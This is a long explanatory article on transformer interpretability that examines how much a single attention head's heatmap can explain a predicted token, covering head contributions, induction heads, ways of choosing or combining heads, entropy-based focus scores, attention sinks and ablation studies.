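# Choosing one attention head to explain a token in a small transformer

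## What does one attention head contribute to a prediction?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At every position in a text, it predicts what comes next. Units called attention heads do much of this work, each copying information from earlier positions to the current one. Researchers who want to explain why a model produced a particular word often show a heatmap of a single head's attention, with the earlier words it drew on shaded darkest. How much the heatmap can explain depends on what that head adds to the prediction. This contribution can be calculated exactly in the smallest models, but only part of it is that simple to calculate in deeper ones.

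### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some small models, single characters. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position and updates through a stack of layers. Each layer normally has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Every head and feed-forward network computes an output from the stream and adds it back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far.

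After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give probabilities. The query position is the one whose next-token prediction we want to explain. The source positions are the query position and all earlier positions, which a head can draw on from the query position.

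### Inside a head

A head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. We write x_j for the residual stream at position j and omit bias terms, which mainly complicate the notation.

The head multiplies the stream at the query position i by W_Q to get a query vector, and the stream at each source position j by W_K to get a key vector. The score for a source position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax over the scores gives the attention row, whose weights a_ij are never negative and sum to 1. The rows for all query positions in a text, stacked together, form the head's attention map.

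The head also multiplies the stream at each source position by W_V to get a value vector. It averages the value vectors using the attention row as weights, then multiplies by W_O to bring the result back to the width of the stream. In one line:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

To apply the formula to an invented example, suppose a model reads "the cat sat . the cat" and must predict the next token. At the second "cat", one head gives weight 0.7 to "sat", 0.2 to the first "the" and 0.1 to the full stop. After multiplication by W_V, W_O and W_U, the vectors at those positions have values of +3, −1 and 0 for the "sat" logit, before weighting by attention. The head's direct contribution to that logit is 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.9. If W_V changed so that the value at "sat" became 0, the direct contribution would fall to −0.2. The attention weights would stay the same,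 and so would a heatmap of them, which is one reason a sharply focused row can mislead.

The example separates the two halves of a head. W_Q and W_K determine how much weight each source position gets. W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from those positions and how that affects the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits. Only the product of the matrices in each pair matters. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), a paper on combining trained models, points out that multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the key matrix leaves the attention scores the same. The individual numbers in a query vector therefore have no fixed meaning.

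To show how far the two halves of an attention head can be separated, Elhage and colleagues propose running an attention-only model (one without feed-forward networks) twice. The first run only records every attention row. The second run keeps those rows fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

The separation also causes visible errors. A one-layer model of this kind learns rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the current word is *in*, raise *mind*". Elhage and colleagues observed that a head which raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The looking half gives weight to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and the copying half then raises both "mind" and "bay" because its output doesn't depend on the query word.

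### Adding the heads up

Each attention head adds its own output to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in its layer. Textbooks usually describe the layer as joining the heads' vectors end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. The two descriptions are equivalent because splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum of the heads' separate outputs.

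In a one-layer attention-only model the sum runs straight through to the logits. With t_j standing for the token at position j, and h numbering the heads:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. Each remaining term belongs to one head. In such a model, a head's contribution to a token is a single number in that head's term.

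Real models normalise the stream before the unembedding by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and applying learned weights. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole stream, including every head's output, so the split is exact only if the divisor is held at the value it took on the text in question. If a head is removed and the model recomputes the divisor, all the other terms change size.

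The algebra does not make any one term larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were significantly engaged in copying, which means raising the logit of whatever token a head attends to. They based this count on a summary measure that they describe as imperfect. Several heads can raise the same token's logit at once.

### What changes with more layers

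In a deeper model, the final residual stream is still a sum, so every head still has a direct contribution. But a head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. An earlier head can therefore change which positions a later head attends to, through the later head's queries or keys, or what it copies, through its values. Earlier heads can also act through feed-forward networks, which transform the heads' outputs non-linearly, so the networks' output cannot be divided exactly among the heads.

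The best-studied case involves two heads. A previous-token head attends to the position just before the query position. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how the first makes the second possible, and "the cat sat . the cat" is enough to follow the steps:

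1. In an early layer, a previous-token head working at "sat" copies in the information that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches positions preceded by "cat".
3. The key at "sat" now carries that information, so "sat" gets a large attention weight.
4. The induction head copies "sat", and the logit for "sat" rises.

A one-layer model has no induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues note, because the mechanism needs heads in different layers.

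The previous-token head writes its essential output at "sat", several positions before the query position. That output is not part of the sum at the second "cat", so the head's direct contribution there doesn't include it. The head's attention row at the second "cat" doesn't reveal it either, because that row points to "the". Drawing only the induction head's row would describe the last step accurately but wouldn't explain how the induction head came to attend to "sat".

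Even a two-layer model can have more connections between heads than a first analysis finds. Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the second-layer heads in their example drew significantly on only one first-layer head, a previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software, and the corrected figure showed additional connections, mainly from a head attending to the last several tokens to two of the induction heads.

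The same thing happens in far larger models, where it is harder to spot. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. They traced this to an earlier head, which had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The heatmap showed attention to "a", but the later head was responding to information that the word itself did not contain.

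### Head numbers and head counts

Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, usually counting from zero, so L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4. The layer number is informative because a head can only read what earlier layers wrote. The head number only indicates where the head's weights are stored. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a character-level model in which each layer's query, key and value matrices have 384 rows, and head *h* is the block of 64 rows starting at row 64*h*, together with the matching columns of the output matrix.

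A head's number is never a reason to choose it. The layer adds its heads' outputs, so their order does not affect the result. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) makes the same point about order. Swapping all four matrices of head 0 with those of head 5 in the same layer leaves the logits unchanged for every possible text, but a program that displays head 0 by default would then show a different attention map. Training also does not tie a task to a particular head number. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained one design from six random starting points and found six different sets of heads doing the same task.

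Even small models have many heads to choose from. The character-level model has four layers of six heads, or 24 in all. Xu's 51-million-parameter model has eight layers of 16, or 128. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12, or 144. For the last token of a 40-token text, its heads produce 144 rows of 40 attention weights each, and any one of those rows could go into a figure.

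Some of these heads have well-documented roles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists ten previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, including L4H11, and six induction heads, including L5H5. It also lists heads in five other classes, for a total of 36, a quarter of the model's heads.

Whatever the head's role, many rows put much of their weight on an attention sink, a position, usually the first token, that receives large attention weight whatever the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured this in the 124-million-parameter model on 300 40-token passages of prose, mathematics and code. Averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 0.563 of their attention, compared with about 0.03 if attention were spread evenly. When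 the researchers blanked out the identity of the first token, the figure only changed to 0.561. Induction heads also attend to the first token, and do nothing, when the current token has not occurred earlier, according to Elhage and colleagues.

Ablation tests a head's effect without relying on its attention row. The researcher replaces the head's output with zero or with its average, runs the model again and compares the predictions. In a one-layer attention-only model with the normalisation held fixed, setting a head's output to zero lowers a token's logit by exactly the head's direct contribution. In a deeper model, the change in the logit can differ widely from the direct contribution, because the ablation also changes the input to every later layer. Ablating the previous-token head in the "cat sat" example could stop the model from predicting "sat", even if that head's direct contribution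 to "sat" were zero.

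## Why does it matter which head is shown?

An attention heatmap usually comes with a claim about the whole model, such as "the model looked at *key*". But the heatmap shows only one head, and another head in the same layer may give most of its weight to a different word. Whoever draws the heatmap has to choose a head. Common choices are the first head in the numbering, a head in the last layer, or the head with the clearest pattern. A head chosen in any of these ways may be unrelated to the predicted token.

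### Four heads and four explanations

In this invented example, a one-layer model has four heads and no feed-forward network, and we hold its normalisation fixed. Its input is a start token followed by "red key opens the", and it predicts "door". The query position is "the".

Each cell in the table is the attention weight that the head gives to that source position, multiplied by the amount the head would add to the "door" logit if it gave that position all of its attention. The cells in a row add up to the head's direct contribution.

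| Head | start token | red | key | opens | the | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.96 × 0 | 0.01 × 2 | 0.01 × 2 | 0.01 × 2 | 0.01 × 2 | 0.08 |
| H2 | 0.05 × 0 | 0.05 × 0 | 0.10 × 1 | 0.75 × 0.4 | 0.05 × 0 | 0.40 |
| H3 | 0.20 × 0 | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.50 × 2.4 | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.10 × 0 | 1.30 |
| H4 | 0.20 × 0.5 | 0.20 × 1 | 0.20 × 4 | 0.20 × 1.5 | 0.20 × 0.5 | 1.50 |

Four reasonable rules for choosing a head pick four different heads. Two of the rules measure focus, or how concentrated an attention row is. One measures selectivity, or how much more attention a head gives to a named kind of position than to others.

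| Rule | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | H1 |
| Largest weight, leaving out the start token | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | H2 |
| Attention to "key", divided by the average for each other position | 0.04 | 0.44 | 4.00 | 1.00 | H3 |
| Direct contribution to "door" | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.50 | H4 |

A reader who saw only H1 would conclude that the model did not use the sentence. H2 would suggest that the verb "opens" led to "door", H3 that "key" did, and H4 that every word counted equally. Each heatmap would accurately show its head's attention row without showing that there were three other heads.

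H1 has the most striking row but the smallest effect. Nearly all of its attention goes to an attention sink, where its effect on "door" is zero. The third rule picks H3 only because we decided in advance to ask about "key". If we had asked about "opens", it would have picked H2, with a ratio of 12.

H4, the head with the largest contribution, is hard to show too. Its attention row is uniform, so its heatmap would be one flat shade, although "key" accounts for 0.80 of its 1.50 contribution. H4 supplies less than half of the four heads' combined contribution of 3.28, and H3 is close behind it.

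### Choosing for convenience

Researchers sometimes say that they chose the head in a published figure for convenience. *When Geometry Aligns* (Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish, 2026) studies the effects of mirror-flipping the internal representations of image models. Some of its experiments use a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, and all of its attention maps show head 0 of the selected layer. An appendix explains that, in a preliminary inspection, head 0 had compact activity on foreground objects, little activity in the background, and a stable, easily interpreted pattern across images. It calls head 0 "a convenient choice for visualization" and notes that the method works with any head.

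That is a reasonable way to pick an illustration, but the reasons all concern how the map looks, not what head 0 adds to the model's output. Using the same map to explain why the model recognised a dog would be circular, because a head chosen for marking the dog will mark it even if the output barely depends on that head.

The first head of the first layer also appears in figures. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, warns that raw attention maps are unreliable as causal explanations. Its own figure of activity inside BERT, a text model Google released in 2018, shows layer 0, head 0. The figure can teach readers how attention works, but it isn't evidence of which head mattered for a particular output.

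Some researchers choose the single head whose explanations look most plausible to people on a validation set. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) lists this as one of two typical "ad-hoc strategies", along with averaging all the heads in a layer. Its alternative is to give every head a weight and learn the weights that make the explanations most useful to someone trying to predict the model's outputs. This at least ties the choice to the model's behaviour, but an explanation can help people predict an output without describing how the model computed it.

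Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, counted how many attention-based explanations a single decision can have. They studied text classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version with six layers. They could average the heads' attention matrices, multiply them or keep just one. They had the same options for layers, and four ways to turn the final matrix into one score per token. With H heads per layer and M layers, this gives (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 explanations. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one decision has 784 possible explanations.

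Mylonas and colleagues compared the candidates with words or sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant, and found that the best candidate varied from text to text. Averaging the heads was best for 27% of the explanations, and multiplying them for 1%. Most individual head numbers were best for 5–7% each, and the sixth for 10%. The single layer chosen most often was the last in DistilBERT, at 13%, but the first in BERT, at 10%, so the last layer was not a safe default.

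These percentages measure agreement with people, which is a weaker test than measuring an effect on the prediction. They also don't always refer to a single head. When the method keeps head 6 and averages over layers, it combines 12 unrelated heads, one from each layer.

Searching for the best candidate separately for each text can also make the improvement look larger than it is. Mylonas and colleagues replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and scored every explanation by how well it matched the resulting changes in probability. On a task about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, BERT's score rose from 0.246 with plain averaging to 0.636 with the search. Much of that rise was built in, because the search selected explanations using the same score. Against the human annotations, the improvement on this task was smaller, from 0.411 to 0.500 on a scale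 where 1 is perfect. On cancer-research abstracts, the score against the annotations fell from 0.554 to 0.511.

### Averaging the heads or taking the maximum

Combining the heads seems to avoid the choice altogether. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the average and the maximum as the two most common ways to do it. With N heads, and with a_ij for the weight that a head gives to source position j from query position i, the formulas are:

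$$\text{average}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} a^h_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{maximum}_{ij} = \max_{h}\, a^h_{ij}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the invented example. For comparison, the last row adds up what all four heads contribute to "door" from each source position.

| | start token | red | key | opens | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
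| Maximum weight | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Total contribution to "door" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.12 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

"Key" accounts for almost two thirds of the total contribution, yet both methods rank it third, behind the start token and "opens". Even without the start token, both would rank "opens" first, ahead of "key".

The average weights every head equally, whatever its effect. H1 contributes almost nothing to "door" but is the main reason the start token has the highest average. Averaging also hides how the heads differ. A position would average 0.20 if all four heads gave it 0.20, or if one gave it 0.80 and the others gave it 0. In a model with 144 heads, a head that put all of its attention on one word would add only 0.007 to that word's average.

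Taking the maximum over heads preserves a strong weight from a single head, but doesn't show which head it came from or whether other heads also gave that position a high weight. One head with no effect on the prediction can determine a position's score. The results also don't sum to 1 (here they sum to 2.61), so we cannot read them as shares of attention.

Neither method can distinguish a source that raises the prediction from one that lowers it. Suppose H3's effect at "key" were −2.4 instead of +2.4. Its direct contribution would be −1.10, and removing the head would make "door" more likely. The attention weights would all stay the same, and so would the average, the maximum and the results of the first three rules in the earlier table.

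Lopardo and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier that labelled a review as positive or negative. The average and the maximum both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods they compared did. Only two methods showed that "questionable" had a negative effect. One, LIME, replaces random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The other multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that embedding.

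They then derived formulas for both methods in a one-layer model with several heads. The leading term in each formula was the attention weight multiplied by the value vector's effect on the output, which is the product in each cell of our first table. Their exact results require a model with one layer and no feed-forward network, and they warn that the formulas may not carry over directly to deeper models.

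Weighting all heads equally can cause problems in larger models too. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) examines methods that use attention to decide which parts of an image a model should keep when it processes images and text together. It argues that these methods implicitly treat all heads as equally informative. Some heads spread their attention over the entire image or concentrate on irrelevant parts, and including them adds noise to the estimate of which parts matter.

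### Three claims about a head

A caption can make three different claims about a head, and each needs its own evidence.

We can check the claim "this head attends to *key*" just by reading one row of attention weights. But the claim is about a position, and the vector there may hold information from other positions, as in the Zambia example.

"This head usually attends to nouns" is a claim about many texts. Testing it requires a sample of texts that includes cases where the pattern could have failed, and a baseline for how much attention nouns would get anyway. It also requires checking texts that weren't used to choose the head, since among 144 heads a few will probably fit almost any description of a single sentence by chance.

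"This head caused the model to predict *door*" is a claim about what would have happened without the head. In their history of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish looking at attention, which shows what the model attended to, from ablation, which shows what the model would do without the head. They still consider heatmaps useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening.

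All three kinds of claim can be true of one head. The previous-token head usually attends to the preceding token. In "the cat sat . the cat", it attends to "the" from the second "cat" and helps to produce "sat". A heatmap of its row at the second "cat" shows only that it attends to "the" there.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the causal claim before most of the work on individual transformer heads. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with an attention mechanism on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

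Attention and gradients agreed only weakly on how to rank the words. On film reviews, their rank correlation averaged about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to about 0.65 when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately. They suggested that recurrent networks mix information from many words into every position, so the attention weight on a position doesn't reflect only the word there.

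In the other test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often succeeded. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacement weights highlighted "was", and the output was 0.01 with both. But when a model detected diabetes in a patient's records, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

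Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and adjusted them independently for each text. This showed that other weights could give the same output, but not that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation without being the only one.

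Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the attention in these models differed less from the original than the weights from the earlier search did. To test whether the new weights were still informative, they used them to guide a simpler model that couldn't use a word's context. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On records of anaemia patients, there was practically no difference. They also found that some tasks hardly needed learned attention. For sorting news articles into world and business, fixed uniform weights scored 0.960 and learned weights scored 0.964.

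In this reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished explanations that seem plausible from those that are faithful to the model, but they didn't propose removing heads. Kadem and Zheng overstate the reply when they credit it with arguing that causal intervention is necessary.

Neither paper could settle which head to show, because the networks in their main experiments had only one set of attention weights per text. The results give good reason to doubt that a large weight alone identifies the cause of a prediction, but they don't show that every transformer head is a bad explanation or that any particular head is a good one.

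One of the 2019 tests, applied to our invented example, shows why the results don't transfer directly. Jain and Wallace also shuffled attention weights at random to see whether the prediction changed. Shuffling H4's weights would change nothing, because they are all 0.20, yet H4 contributes more to "door" than any other head. Swapping H3's weights on "key" and the start token would cut its contribution from 1.30 to 0.58. The test measures whether it matters where a head attends, but a head can contribute a great deal even when changing where it attends makes no difference.

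## Does the most sharply focused head explain the token?

The most sharply focused head does not necessarily explain the token. In the "door" example, H1 had the sharpest attention row and the smallest effect, and experiments that remove heads have found only a loose link between focus and importance. A head that gives nearly all of its attention to one word produces a clear heatmap, which can be mistaken for evidence. Focus is easy to measure because it depends only on the attention row, but it therefore leaves out what the head copies.

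### Measuring focus

The simplest score is the largest weight in the row, which ignores how the head divides the rest of its attention. Entropy uses every weight. For a query position i that can see n source positions, the entropy and its normalised version are:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\ln a_{ij} \qquad\qquad \tilde{H}_i = \frac{H_i}{\ln n}$$

Low entropy means sharp focus. The entropy is 0 if one position gets all the attention and ln n if all n positions get equal shares. Since that maximum grows with n, dividing by ln n puts rows of different lengths on the same scale, from 0 to 1. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so its row must be left out because ln 1 is 0 and the division is undefined.

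Top weight and normalised entropy can rank attention rows differently. A row with 0.5 on each of two positions out of five has a normalised entropy of 0.43. A row with 0.6 on one position and 0.1 on each of the other four has a larger top weight, but its normalised entropy is 0.76.

The next table gives the entropies of the four heads in the "door" example. For the last column, we delete the start token and divide the remaining weights by their sum.

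| Head | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Normalised, without the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| H2 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| H3 | 1.36 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| H4 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the start token included, the ranking by focus is the reverse of the ranking by direct contribution. We chose the numbers, so this only shows that a reversal is possible. Deleting the start token moves H1 from the sharpest head to one of the two most diffuse, because its other four weights are all 0.01 and each becomes 0.25. H2 becomes the sharpest head, although it contributes less than a third as much to "door" as H3 or H4.

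Describing a head's usual focus requires averaging over many texts, and the order of the steps matters. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, warn against averaging the attention maps first and then computing the entropy. Suppose a head gives all its attention to the second of five positions in one text and to the fourth in another. Its entropy is 0 both times, but the averaged row has 0.5 on each of the two positions, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.43. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

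The error affects some heads more than others. A previous-token head attends to the same relative position in every text, so its averaged map stays sharp. The position an induction head attends to depends on the content, so averaging would make its map look diffuse.

### Why focus might matter

When a head's attention row is concentrated, its output comes almost entirely from one position, so we can say where the information came from. A diffuse row blends vectors from many positions. Focused heads are therefore easier to describe, but focus alone doesn't make them more important to the prediction.

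*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes the heads with the lowest entropy as the most informative. In models with 10 to 32 heads per layer, it keeps those heads and sets the output of the others to zero.

The classic evidence for a link between a head's focus and its importance comes from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French, concentrating on the 48 heads that process the English sentence. They defined a head's "confidence" as its largest attention weight, averaged over the tokens in a set of sentences. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the logit of the model's top choice and works backwards, dividing that value among the units that contributed to it.

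Confidence and importance agreed "to a reasonable extent". Heads that nearly always pointed to an adjacent word tended to rank high on both, with an average largest weight above 0.8. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence, so choosing the most confident head in that layer would have missed it. Its largest weight was usually modest but tended to fall on the rarest words in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, the head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences, not counting those made up entirely of very common words.

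Voita and colleagues left the end-of-sentence symbol out of their confidence score because it isn't a real word. Their result therefore supports a score corrected for one likely attention sink, and is weaker evidence for using the raw largest weight. They also measured importance over many sentences, whereas explaining one token requires finding the head that mattered for that token.

A more recent result supports focus as a signal about the whole model. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) used attention to predict whether a language model's answer was right. They measured the spread of each attention row as 1 minus the sum of its squared weights, which also indicates how easily further training would change the row. They averaged this measure over all heads in each of five models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and expected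 errors to be more likely when the spread was higher.

On five question sets, this average separated right from wrong answers with a mean score of 0.736, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next best method that needed no training scored 0.685. So attention spread carries information about the output. But the method averages over every head, so we can't tell from these results which head to show.

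### What happens when researchers remove focused heads

If focus identified important heads, removing the sharpest heads first should harm a model more than removing heads at random. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison for BERT's 144 heads. The table shows average scores over eight language tasks, on which the complete model scored 86.80. The last column shows the scores when heads are removed in order of a gradient-based estimate of how much the model's error depends on each head's output, lowest first.

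| Heads removed | At random | Sharpest first | Lowest gradient score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 |

Removing the sharpest tenth of heads, about 14, lowered scores by less than one point and did slightly less harm than removing heads at random, plausibly because many of the very sharpest heads are idle. Removing the sharpest 30% did clearly more harm than random removal, so some focused heads were important. Removing the sharpest 50% did more harm than random removal on average, but less on five of the eight tasks. These results are too inconsistent to justify choosing a head because it has the lowest entropy.

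Choi and colleagues conclude that entropy is useful alongside the gradient score. They argue that two heads can have the same gradient score even if one attends to a single word and the other to the whole sentence. With 30% of heads removed, a weighted combination that favours focused heads scored 85.20, compared with 84.47 for the gradient score alone. With 50% removed, the scores were 81.43 and 79.50. They tuned the weighting for each task and level of removal, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

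Guo and Sheridan (2026) also compared entropy with gradients in *Greedy-Gnorm*, using BERT and three related models. With their gradient method, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.8% to about 90% when fewer than a fifth of its heads were left. Ranking by entropy did worse in all four models. They then reversed each ranking to remove the heads ranked most important first. Accuracy collapsed under the gradient ranking, as it should if the ranking is informative, but fell more slowly and erratically under the entropy ranking.

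The comparison isn't quite even, because Guo and Sheridan recalculated the gradient scores after every removal but computed the entropies only once. Part of the difference may therefore come from outdated entropy scores. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the entropy ranking. They treat low-entropy heads as important in the introduction, but call high-entropy heads "the most informative" when describing the reversed test. The experiment is better evidence that entropy ranks heads poorly than that focused heads are unimportant.

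### Idle heads can look the sharpest

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy. In the simplified model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), each input has one relevant token, and heads that don't attend to it have to attend to irrelevant ones. A modified softmax that lets the weights sum to less than 1 reduces this attention to irrelevant tokens.

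In trained language models, much of the leftover attention goes to a sink, as in the later layers of GPT-2 small. A head attending mostly to a sink can have a largest weight close to 1 and an entropy close to 0, so it will rank among the best heads to show on both focus scores.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested ways to identify idle heads. A later version of the study covers 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, much larger than GPT-2 small, and compares 12 scores, with a thirteenth in an appendix. Six are basic scores:

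- the average attention to the first token
- the average entropy of the attention rows
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output over all tokens

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer. The entropy score marks low-entropy heads as idle, so it would remove the kind of head that *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* keeps.

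For each score, the researchers zeroed the output of the heads it marked as idle, chosen separately for each input, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With the best score for each model, they could silence an average of 12.18% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With attention to the first token as the score, they could silence only 4.61%. The comparison favors the first figure, which uses the best of 11 alternative scores for each model, but the gap was similar or larger on two other benchmarks.

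The best score overall was the average length of a head's output, divided by the layer's average. It found the most removable heads in 8 of the 14 models on MMLU and was among the top three scores in 13. Attention to the first token was best in three. Entropy wasn't the best score for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

Measuring attention to the first token misses idle heads partly because models use different tokens as attention sinks. Qwen2.5-7B mainly uses the second token, and OLMo-2-7B divides the attention between two sinks. The score also depends heavily on the text. To mark 15% of heads as idle in one OLMo-2 model, the researchers had to set the threshold at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on a set of questions about everyday physics. The thresholds for output length were much closer, at 0.457 and 0.435.

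Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that some heads whose attention looked idle still had substantial outputs. Sharp attention to a sink is therefore a reason to check a head's output, but it doesn't prove that the head is inactive.

### Two focused heads, one needed

Another problem, besides sinks, is that two heads can have almost the same focus and very different effects. Gupta and colleagues found such a pair in one layer of TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables instead of the next word in a text. The version they used has 18 layers, with three heads per layer for attention between columns. The model groups the columns into blocks, which serve as its tokens.

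In one experiment, each row of the table had three random numbers, a, b and c, and the model had to predict a × b + c. Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had a normalised entropy of about 0.22. With the four blocks in this task, a head would score roughly that if it gave 0.94 of its attention to one block. Removing head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model, while removing head 0 changed almost nothing.

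The same pair of heads behaved similarly on a second task, in which the model had to add 50 numbers and square the total. Their entropies were 0.22 and 0.24. Removing head 2 had an effect of 0.066, while removing head 0 again had almost no effect. We can't tell from two artificial tasks how common such pairs are, but a single pair is enough to refute the idea that equally focused heads are equally important.

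Gupta and colleagues go further in an appendix and call focused attention "necessary but not sufficient" for a head to matter. Their results support the claim that it isn't sufficient, but not the claim that it's necessary. Removing head 1 in layer 17 had an effect of 0.035 on the second task, although the lowest entropy they report for a head 1 in any layer was 0.63. The first-layer head that Voita and colleagues found is another counterexample.

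Head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are different heads, but the paper describes them as one head that is active in different layers on different tasks. This doesn't affect the comparison within the first layer.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights, as in the last column of the entropy table. This removes H1 from the top of the ranking, but it can also make a head look sharply focused on a word that gets little of its attention. Suppose a head gives 0.96 to the start token, 0.037 to "key" and 0.001 to each of the other three words. After rescaling, "key" has a weight of 0.925, even though all four words together get only 4% of the head's attention. Anyone using this correction should therefore also report how much attention went to tokens other than the sink.

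The correction also requires knowing where the sinks are. Leaving out the first token doesn't help if a model's sink is the second token, or with BERT, where separator symbols and punctuation attract much of the attention.

A better correction takes account of what the head copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced the idea of multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy from that position. With v_j for that vector after both W_V and W_O, the score for a source position is:

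$$s_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

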